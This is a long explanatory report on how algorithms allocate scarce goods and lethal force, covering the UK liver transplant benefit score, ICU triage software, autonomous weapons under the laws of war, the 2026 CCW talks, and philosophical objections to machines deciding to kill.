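|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 4 years | 6 months |
| Expected survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Years gained over a lifetime | 26 | 11.5 |
| Years gained within the next five years | 1.5 | 4 |

A rule that maximises expected life-years gives the liver to the woman, and one that favours the most urgent patient gives it to the man. A benefit score with a five-year limit also favours the man, because it leaves out nearly all the years she would gain from a transplant. The last row assumes that within those five years she would live three years on average without a transplant and he would live six months, while either would live about 4.5 years with one.

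It may still be right to treat him first, because she can wait and he can't. Let *p* be the chance that she gets another liver in time. If he gets the first one, the two can expect 12 + 30*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 16 + 26*p* years between them. If she gets it and he then dies after six months, they can expect 30.5. Treating him first gives more years whenever *p* is above about 56%. But this calculation makes the urgency rule look better than it is, because it leaves out whoever would otherwise have received the second liver. It also leaves out the harm of waiting. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News (*Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*) that his younger patients deteriorate on the list, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

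### Why younger patients waited longer

Before the scheme began, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. The BBC reported that the gap had since grown to 156 days.

Narayanan and colleagues attribute younger patients' disadvantage to the five-year limit. Younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive for five years without a transplant, and about equally likely to do so with one, so their predicted benefit is smaller. The developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

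The limit also undermined the reason for using a benefit score at all. Predicted survival with a transplant was about 4.5 years for most groups, so the score mainly measured how soon people would die without one. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme to the BBC on those grounds, saying it should prevent deaths on the list and help those most in need. That aim is respectable, but NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* also promises more life-years from each donated organ, and the two aims can favour different patients. Follow-up studies confirmed that the scheme saved more lives than the system it replaced, although Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing of livers explains part of the improvement.

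The youngest adults do not always gain most from a transplant. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* puts the average gain at 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for older patients. But no study can yet observe survival decades after a recent transplant, and these averages count survival only up to a fixed number of years, so they probably understate the gain for the young.

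A second fault affected people with liver cancer. Other things being equal, the software predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than patients without cancer. It used separate models for the two groups, built from different data, which may explain both the error and why it was hard to spot. For about three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers corrected this in 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

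### Intensive care and triage

A hospital could similarly rank patients for its last intensive-care bed by estimating each person's chance of survival with and without it.

| Patient | Chance of survival with the bed | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| B | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| C | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

Patient C needs the bed most urgently, but Patient B would benefit most from it. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns of the same problem in allocating livers, where a "sickest first" rule without a limit can give an organ to someone too ill to benefit. Unlike a liver, a bed can be reassigned, so a hospital has to decide whether a new patient with better prospects may displace one already in it.

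Current software has a more modest role. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) lists approved products that predict sepsis, falling blood pressure, or death or readmission within seven days. It also describes how software could rank every patient on a unit by how likely they are to deteriorate in the next six hours, so that staff know whom to see first. A clinician would decide, but automation bias may lead busy staff to follow the ranking without question.

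Freyer and colleagues note that purely administrative tools, including some that inform how hospitals allocate resources, would typically not count as medical devices. A program that influences who gets a bed could therefore face less regulatory scrutiny than one that analyzes X-rays.

In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, explores whether software can reflect the judgment of trusted human decision-makers in emergencies where experts may disagree about the right answer, such as battlefield triage. Such software would reproduce the priorities of the people it imitates, so a wounded soldier's place in the queue could depend on which medic the developers chose as a model.

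### What to settle in public

Predicting survival is a suitable task for a machine, because researchers can compare its predictions with what happens to patients. But whether ten extra years for one person matter more than saving another from death this month is a moral question that data can't answer. The developers of the five-year limit partly answered that question when they set the limit, although they treated it as a matter of data. Narayanan and colleagues argue that debates about fairness focus too much on the facts a program uses and too little on what it predicts.

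A public body should therefore decide what counts as benefit, over what period, which personal features may matter, and how to weigh urgency against years gained. Software can then apply these decisions to each patient. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for peer review of the liver score's calculation, a clear public explanation and a review of how it weights age. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, a review of the scheme is complete and moving into implementation.

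Public decisions need limits too. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues regard the values in a car's software as a political matter, and judge political decisions by how well they serve the ends a community has chosen for itself. On its own, this standard seems to let a majority give the rich more protection. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, which builds on Kant's theory of justice, would rule this out because it argues that the law must resolve conflicts between strict duties in a way that respects everyone's equal freedom, whatever most people prefer.

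Foot argued that duties not to kill are weightier than duties to give aid. This may explain why age can count in allocating organs but not in choosing whom a car hits. Every pedestrian has a right not to be run over, and being 70 does not weaken it. Nobody has a right to a particular liver, so a transplant service can consider how much each patient would gain, as long as it gives every patient's claim a fair hearing. It should still be careful about using age to measure benefit, because a healthy 65-year-old may gain more than a frail 45-year-old.

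### A fixed rule or a doctor's judgment

Before 2018, the transplant centre that was first offered a liver chose which of its patients would get it. Doctors could notice things that no formula included, but two similar patients could have different chances because they lived in different regions or had different doctors. A national rule treats similar patients alike, and patients can check how it treats them, which they could hardly do with a surgeon's private judgment. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, used a web app that calculates the score and found how much her age counted against her.

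A fixed rule also repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used, as happened with cancer patients, and it works badly for unusual patients. Meredith, who had a rare combination of conditions, found that no doctor could override her score and that she had no right of appeal. An NHS Blood and Transplant policy mentions mechanisms for exceptional cases that its guidelines don't cover, but these mechanisms are of little use to a patient whose doctors don't know how the score works.

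For organs, a published rule with a workable way to make exceptions is fairer than a rigid score or unrecorded judgment. Doctors who depart from the ranking should give their reasons to a panel, because every exception moves somebody else down the list. If the same kind of exception keeps coming up, the service should change the rule. When a self-driving car has half a second left to act, there is no time for a panel to review an exception, so the car's rule has to be simple enough to work without exceptions. This is another reason to leave out age and status.

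Public rules can also change for everyone at once. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in the UK had waited five times longer than adults for a heart. Under the old rules, they came behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Some adults will wait longer as a result, and they too can see and challenge the rule.

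## Can an autonomous weapon obey the laws of war, and what limits do states propose?

Transplant software applies a published rule to facts that hospitals have already recorded, but an autonomous weapon would have to apply the laws of war to facts that it gathers itself, within seconds, about people who may be trying to deceive it. Those laws bind the people who use the weapon, so saying that the weapon "obeys" them means that its users can rely on it to make only lawful attacks.

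### How the weapons pick targets

Warships have carried autonomous weapons for decades. The American Phalanx gun searches the sky with radar, measures the speed and course of each object it detects, and checks whether the object is approaching fast enough and could hit the ship. If so, and if the crew has switched the gun to automatic, it opens fire and tracks both the missile and its own bullets to correct its aim. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that crews of such systems watch but do not approve each shot. He considers the risk fairly limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures.

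He is more worried about weapons that search for targets. Some loitering munitions circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar, then dive onto it. The signal reveals the radar's presence, but not whether the radar stands on a building that civilians also use.

Many Ukrainian attack drones have a more limited function called target lock. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays a description by Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian regiment. The operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software then follows the marked object and steers the drone towards it, even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds of flight. The Hornet drone can also lose its link without jamming, because it communicates through a Starlink terminal and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from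 the satellites.

Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person has chosen does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. Once the drone loses its link to the operator, nobody can call it off, so it will still hit a truck it has locked on to even if a child runs up to the truck. An artillery shell in flight can't be called off either.

A weapon with target lock can be only a small step from an autonomous one. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones towards Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the routes, but on this account software made at least part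 of the final choice. Parked bombers are nearly ideal targets for such software because they are large, distinctive and plainly military.

### What is known about their use

Reports from November 2026 disagree about whether armies already use autonomous weapons to attack people and vehicles. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, an AFP report, cites analysts who say that Russia has deployed such weapons in Ukraine and that the United States has used them in Iran, though not yet widely. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the German news agency DPA, reports that experts see no evidence so far that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield has a human in the loop to a significant degree, but he presumably knows Ukraine's systems better than Russia's.

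Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions, and the rest is about facts that outsiders can seldom check. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. A video of a drone striking a truck looks the same whether a pilot steered the drone, a pilot marked the truck, or the drone found the truck on its own. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* cites a UN count of more than 1,630 civilians killed by drones in Sudan between January and October 2026, but adds that such deaths do not establish that the targeting was autonomous.

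Software that recommends targets to people is much more common. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. As far as anyone has reported, people still approved the strikes, but automation bias is a serious danger at that pace. Rickli criticises the talks in Geneva for leaving such software out.

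### What a machine would have to recognise

| Rule | What the law requires of an attacker | What a machine would have to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives | Who is fighting, with or without a uniform, and whether a vehicle or building has a military use now |
| Protection of people out of the fight | Spare anyone who surrenders or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless | A raised hand, a white flag or a body too badly hurt to resist, and tricks that imitate them |
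| Proportionality | Call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage | How many civilians are nearby, including indoors, and what destroying the target is worth at that moment |

*Distinction* is easiest with objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service, looking the same throughout. People are harder still to classify, because a farmer with a rifle may be guarding his goats and an unarmed man may be directing mortar fire by phone. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of these rules, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in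 case of doubt, so a machine would also need a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

Even if software recognizes fighters accurately, many of its targets may be civilians when it is used where fighters are few. Suppose it correctly identifies 99% of fighters and mistakes only 1% of civilians for fighters. In a village with ten fighters and 990 civilians, it would pick out about ten of each, so about half the people it attacked would be civilians. On a front line with 990 fighters and ten civilians, it would pick out about 980 fighters and have about a one-in-ten chance of picking out any civilians.

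*Surrender and wounds* can be hard to recognize, and a soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon took off may have given up by the time it arrives. The law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they do not then fight or try to escape. From above, a man raising his arms to surrender can look like one lifting a rocket launcher, and someone lying still may be unconscious or taking cover. Human drone pilots also misread these signs, but they can circle and look again, and some have led surrendering soldiers to captivity. The problem doesn't arise for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

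*Proportionality* requires whoever plans an attack to estimate the likely harm to civilians and compare it with the military advantage of hitting the target. There is no fixed formula for this comparison. A camera may miss a family asleep in a cellar, and it cannot show the commander's plan, on which the advantage depends. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage while an armoured column is approaching it, but none an hour later if the column has turned back.

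### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepts that these tasks are hard. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that to be worth using, machines need only follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

In some respects, an autonomous weapon would not have to behave very well to match human soldiers. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, which found that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. About one in ten reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat people.

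A robot has no friends to avenge and no life of its own to protect, so it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, whereas a frightened soldier at a checkpoint might shoot first. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988, for example, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending to attack.

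These facts show that soldiers could do better, but they are not evidence of how a robot would behave. Fear and anger also don't explain all unlawful or mistaken killing. In August 2021 a US drone crew watched a white car in Kabul for hours before commanders ordered a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The car posed no danger to the crew, and the Air Force's investigation blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. A machine might have been less prone to confirmation bias, but it could have made the same mistake if it had received the same intelligence about a white car. Removing emotion also removes pity, which sometimes makes soldiers hold fire when the law would let them shoot.

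### How the ethical governor works

Arkin proposed software to keep a weapon within the law, and tested a prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

1. The governor turns sensor readings and information about the mission into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "there is a hospital nearby".
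2. It compares these statements with a list of constraints. Some are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war. Others are obligations to attack, which come from the orders for the mission.
3. It permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one order calls for the attack. Otherwise the weapon holds its fire.
4. It estimates the damage from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every option exceeds the harm allowed for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

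If an attack causes more harm than the software predicted, a separate component raises a number that stands in for guilt. As the number passes set thresholds, the robot loses access to its more destructive weapons for the rest of the mission.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the strike because its rules prohibited attacks on such sites. Arkin based the scene on a real case in Afghanistan, where US forces chose not to bomb a large group of Taliban at a funeral.

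The simulation gave the drone the facts that matter most, such as which people were fighters and where the cemetery was. It therefore tested whether the governor could apply rules to a correct description of the scene, which computers do well, but not whether a machine could produce that description from a shaky camera image. Vision software has improved greatly since 2009 and can now describe many scenes in words, so recognition is less difficult than it was. But surrendering soldiers rarely appear in training data, and an enemy has good reason to disguise a tank as a bus.

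### Whether proportionality can become a rule

Better recognition would not answer the objection that proportionality requires judgment. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that the test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the circumstances, not a calculation, and that no programmer can foresee all the circumstances. The ICRC similarly holds that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require human judgment in the particular context, and that people cannot delegate the legal assessment to a machine.

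A defender of the governor can point out that armies already reduce proportionality to numbers. In Iraq, the US military required approval from a higher level of command for any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. If officers can apply such a threshold, perhaps a machine can too.

But that figure determined only who had to make the judgment. A strike expected to kill one civilian could still be unlawful if the target was worthless. Arkin's governor also depends on people, because someone must enter how important each target is. That value can go out of date while the weapon is in the air, as with the bridge, and the governor would keep using the old value unless someone could send it an update.

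So the objection is strong where civilians are likely to be present and the value of a target can change. It has little force in a minefield-like zone of open sea, where there is no civilian harm to weigh against destroying an incoming missile. Arkin has supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until they can meet the standard he set, so for now his view is closer to his critics' than it first appears.

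### What evidence would decide between them

Arkin's claim is a prediction that tests could, in principle, confirm or refute. Researchers would give soldiers and machines the same scenes, including surrenders, casualties and civilians with tools that look like weapons, and count the wrongful attacks by each. They would also have to count the lawful targets each missed, because a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful attacks. Data from real operations would then show whether the results held up against an enemy trying to fool the machine.

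By the same arithmetic as for car fleets, an army would need about 3,000 engagements without an error to be 95% confident that its weapon picks a wrong target in fewer than one in 1,000. If the enemy changed tactics halfway through, the earlier engagements would be less informative.

Little of this evidence is public. Armies keep target profiles and failure rates secret because an enemy could use them to hide. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but not to publish the review. Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to a regulator, but no comparable body collects reports on autonomous weapons. Data on soldiers are also poor because armies often dispute how many civilians they have killed.

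The few well-documented accidents include errors by both people and machines. On the *Vincennes*, people misread correct information from a machine. In 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a hostile missile, the crew accepted the classification, and both airmen on the Tornado died.

### Limits on offer

While the evidence stays secret, states have to set limits without knowing how reliable the weapons are. The ICRC has proposed some of the most detailed limits. An expert group of states agreed on much looser ones in September 2026, and the US Defense Department has its own directive.

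| | ICRC proposal | Expert group's elements | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Ban | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war | Realistic testing before use |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No specific ban | No ban, but senior officials must approve |
| Attacks on objects | Only objects that are military by nature | Any military objective | Any military objective |
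| Human part | Supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate | Control and human judgment sufficient to comply with the law | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Legal force | A new binding treaty | None of its own | Binding on the US military |

### The Red Cross criteria

The ICRC's limits follow from a demanding reading of existing law. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot know which target it will strike, so the ICRC says the user must be able to judge in advance that any strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area where it operates and for as long as it is active. Under this requirement, the machine's ability to recognise a surrender matters less, because a commander must not send it where anyone might surrender to it.

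That explains the proposed ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. A separate objection, based on dignity, is that a machine wrongs even a lawful target by choosing to kill him.

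For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the type of target, on the area, duration and scale of the operation, and on use near civilians. The limit on duration matters because a military target can return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Suppose a vehicle carrying soldiers has a 2% chance each hour of going back to civilian use. The risk of hitting a civilian vehicle is then 2% if the weapon strikes after one hour and about 38% if it strikes after 24 hours.

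Military planners will find the rule on supervision the most awkward. The ICRC wants people to be able to intervene in time and switch the weapon off or, where necessary, for the weapon to destroy or disable itself. But armies in Ukraine want more autonomy because jamming cuts the link people would need to intervene. A strict version of the rule would require a weapon to stop when it loses contact, which is when armies most want it to continue.

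### What states agreed on 4 September 2026

States discuss these limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After three years of talks, its expert group agreed by consensus on a "set of elements of an instrument", a list of what possible rules could contain. The text is not binding, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

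The elements cover any system that can find, choose and fatally attack a target with no action by its operator. The chair explained at the session on 4 September that this definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The definition does not cover a weapon that attacks a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. So a drone with only target lock would probably not be covered, but one that can also search for its own targets would be.

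In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the definition has clear boundaries. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. Read literally, the definition could make a radar part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might feed data to such a network, and states might then have to review the radar's legality.

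The remaining elements affirm that the laws of war apply, restrict systems that cannot comply with them, require control and human judgment, and list ways to reduce risk and preserve accountability. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair said the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

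States cut a lot from the draft to reach consensus. In August, the ICRC had called it essential to keep the draft's requirements of predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped both, along with explainability, traceability, ethical considerations and all references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Dropping traceability matters for the dispute about Arkin because investigators would need records of what a weapon detected and why it fired to compare it with soldiers. The draft had never included a ban on targeting people, and negotiators had already removed a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

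Even the states that agreed to the phrase "human judgment" interpret it differently. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

### US policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The directive calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgment. US officials say the term is deliberately flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it by hand. An officer who considers these questions once, before launch, could satisfy the directive.

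The directive allows autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. Supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in early September, but in November Gulf News still summed up US policy with the old phrase. France uses similar language about "appropriate control" by a commander, but it bans fully autonomous lethal weapons and permits only partly autonomous ones.

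The US government has also resisted limits from its suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

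### The Geneva review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's elements. Most states wanted a treaty. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on new rules. allAfrica names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at once. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and suggested taking five years to write them, IBTimes UK reports.

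The CCW works by consensus, so every party has a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft required states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

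The resulting mandate runs for two years. Anews reports that an expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be that of a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to binding rules remained open. The mandate doesn't specify what the instrument will prohibit or whether it will be binding. The conference president told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons the laws of war already prohibit and which ones states may merely regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

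Reports conflict over which side France and Germany took. According to IBTimes UK, NPR counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing the Guardian, lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

### Arguments for and against a treaty

Russia argues that existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing case for extra prohibitions, that such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The claim about reducing harm resembles Arkin's, but the delegate gave no figures to support it. Turkey, which also opposes a binding treaty, wants to protect legitimate research and trade secrets.

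Supporters agree that the existing law applies, but object that it leaves unclear whether a commander may send an autonomous weapon over a town for six hours. Austria warned at the same meeting that, without common rules, each state would settle such questions for itself and the law would fragment. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants states to act before technology outpaces diplomacy. The CCW's parties set a precedent for acting early when they banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely.

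Supporters of a treaty are right that general rules leave too much open, but compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone with target lock and one that chooses its own targets may be a few lines of code. Limits on where and for how long armies use such weapons would be somewhat easier to check than limits on software, since outsiders can at least see where drones fly.

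Some campaigners now want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that promotes international law, as saying that states had put off a decision for two more years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Willing states wrote the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, where no opponent could veto them. The United States, Russia and China never joined either ban, although the stigma attached to mines led many other armies to give them up. Such restraint can weaken when war is near, as when five of Russia's neighbours left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026.

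## Is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill a lawful target?

Suppose engineers build a weapon that kills only people whom a soldier could lawfully kill. It never mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it notices every surrender, and it calls off any attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. Many people would still find it repugnant. A speaker at the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traced the horror of autonomous weapons to three things: machines with their own ideas about whom to harm, the absence of humans from the decision, and machines that know too little to be accurate. This weapon would still have the first two problems.

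No existing autonomous weapon can be relied on to attack only lawful targets, but imagining one that could lets us separate the objections that better engineering could resolve from those it could not. Philosophers call an objection deontological if it counts against an act even when the act would have the best results. If a deontological objection to autonomous weapons succeeds, a lower death toll is not enough to justify them.

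### Can anyone reduce moral judgment to rules?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The first is a reason to doubt that a flawless weapon is possible.

1. Killing justly in war requires moral judgment.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules that a computer could apply.
3. A machine can only apply rules.
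4. Therefore no machine can reliably judge whom it is right to kill.

Purves and colleagues accept that, compared with soldiers, machines may make far fewer factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and fewer mistakes of execution, such as firing too late. Their argument is about mistakes in weighing moral considerations once all the facts are known.

Rival schools of moral philosophy support the second premise. John Stuart Mill, who judged actions by their consequences, wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Followers of Kant need judgment to work out which principle an action falls under. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds that even the rule against murder depends on concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice, because the same act of killing may be murder, self-defence or a lawful act of war.

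MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, replies that no single person has to master all of morality either. Police officers decide whom to arrest but do not write the law or determine guilt, and a private has fewer decisions to make than a general. A machine would need to do only one of these jobs, about as well as the fallible people who do it now. MacIntosh also thinks that applying rules is easier to automate than perception. Tax software can work out what someone owes, but teaching a machine to recognise a signature on a cheque was much harder. His reply is convincing for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, but less convincing for judgments of proportionality, which depend on a changing battle plan.

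The third premise is weaker now than it was in 2015. Machines can now use learned policies instead of written rules, so philosophers' failure to write down good judgment does not show that a machine could never match it. A learned policy might still draw the wrong lesson from its examples, especially where people disagree about the right answer. But Purves and colleagues think something would still be missing even if the policy always gave the answer that a wise and well-informed soldier would give.

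### The sociopathic soldier

Their second argument is the right-reasons objection.

1. There is a serious moral objection to killing someone in war unless the decision to kill is made for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons.
3. Therefore there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill, even if the target is lawful.

The first premise has a long history. According to Cutright, in *Empathy and Jus in bello*, early writers on just war considered right intention essential to soldiers' conduct as well as to the decision to go to war. The second premise depends on what it means to act for a reason. One account requires a belief and a desire, while another requires the agent to see some fact as counting in favour of the action. Purves and colleagues argue that a computer can meet neither requirement. Its software may detect that a man is carrying a rifle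 and fire the weapon as a result, but nothing in the machine regards the rifle as a reason to kill him.

To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopath who fights in a just war. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an action would cause as a reason against it. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even though he kills only lawful targets and his results are as good as anyone else's. The same is true of a racist who joins the army because he longs to kill members of a particular ethnic group, and who finds that the enemy soldiers belong to it. Armies cannot screen out every such recruit, but Purves and colleagues see a great difference between failing to keep out a few sociopaths and choosing to fight wars with large numbers of them, as an army would in effect be doing if it used autonomous weapons.

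However, the unease may come from the danger a real sociopath poses. He might carry out an unlawful order as calmly as a lawful one, or kill a prisoner when nobody is watching. People who hear the story may keep reacting to that danger even when told to ignore it, although a flawless weapon does not pose it. People also often judge an act separately from its motive. If a firefighter carries a child out of a burning house only to get on television, the rescue is still right. Defenders of the objection can answer that killing, unlike rescue, needs special justification, but that alone does not show that the justification must be in the killer's mind.

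Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later acknowledged a further problem. Their paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, points out that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred or revenge, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

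The most important reply is that the commander's reasons may be enough. A rifle has no reasons, and nobody objects to it on those grounds. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly notes that the military robots of the near future "inherit their goals from us". In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) warns that a version of the objection applied to going to war would also seem to condemn guided missiles, because computers steer them. Presumably nobody wants to replace guided missiles with the unguided bombs of the Second World War.

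This reply works well when one reason covers everyone the weapon might kill. An officer who launches it at an advancing armoured column knows why every crew in the column is a lawful target. The reply works less well when a weapon searches a city for a week and selects one man because he is planting a bomb and another because he is directing mortar fire by phone. Both may be lawful targets, but no one who can understand the reason for killing either man has considered it. The commander had a reason to launch the weapon, but only a general assurance that the people it killed would be lawful targets.

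The objection also has the odd consequence of applying to a smarter landmine that could recognise soldiers and spare children, but not to an ordinary one, which does not choose its victims. Purves and colleagues accept this consequence, but they do not conclude that armies should keep the ordinary mine, because the ability to spare civilians is a moral improvement that has to be weighed against the objection.

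### Respect between enemies

Sparrow looks for the wrong in the relation between the killer and the person killed. He draws on *War and Massacre*, a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject". A soldier who shoots an enemy because the enemy is fighting responds to something about that person, whereas one who bombs a town to frighten its government uses the inhabitants to put pressure on someone else.

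1. Killing in war is permissible only if the killer respects the target as a person, which includes acknowledging what makes that person a legitimate target.
2. Only a moral agent can show such respect.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no moral agent decides that this person should die.
4. Therefore killing with an autonomous weapon is wrong, however accurate the weapon is.

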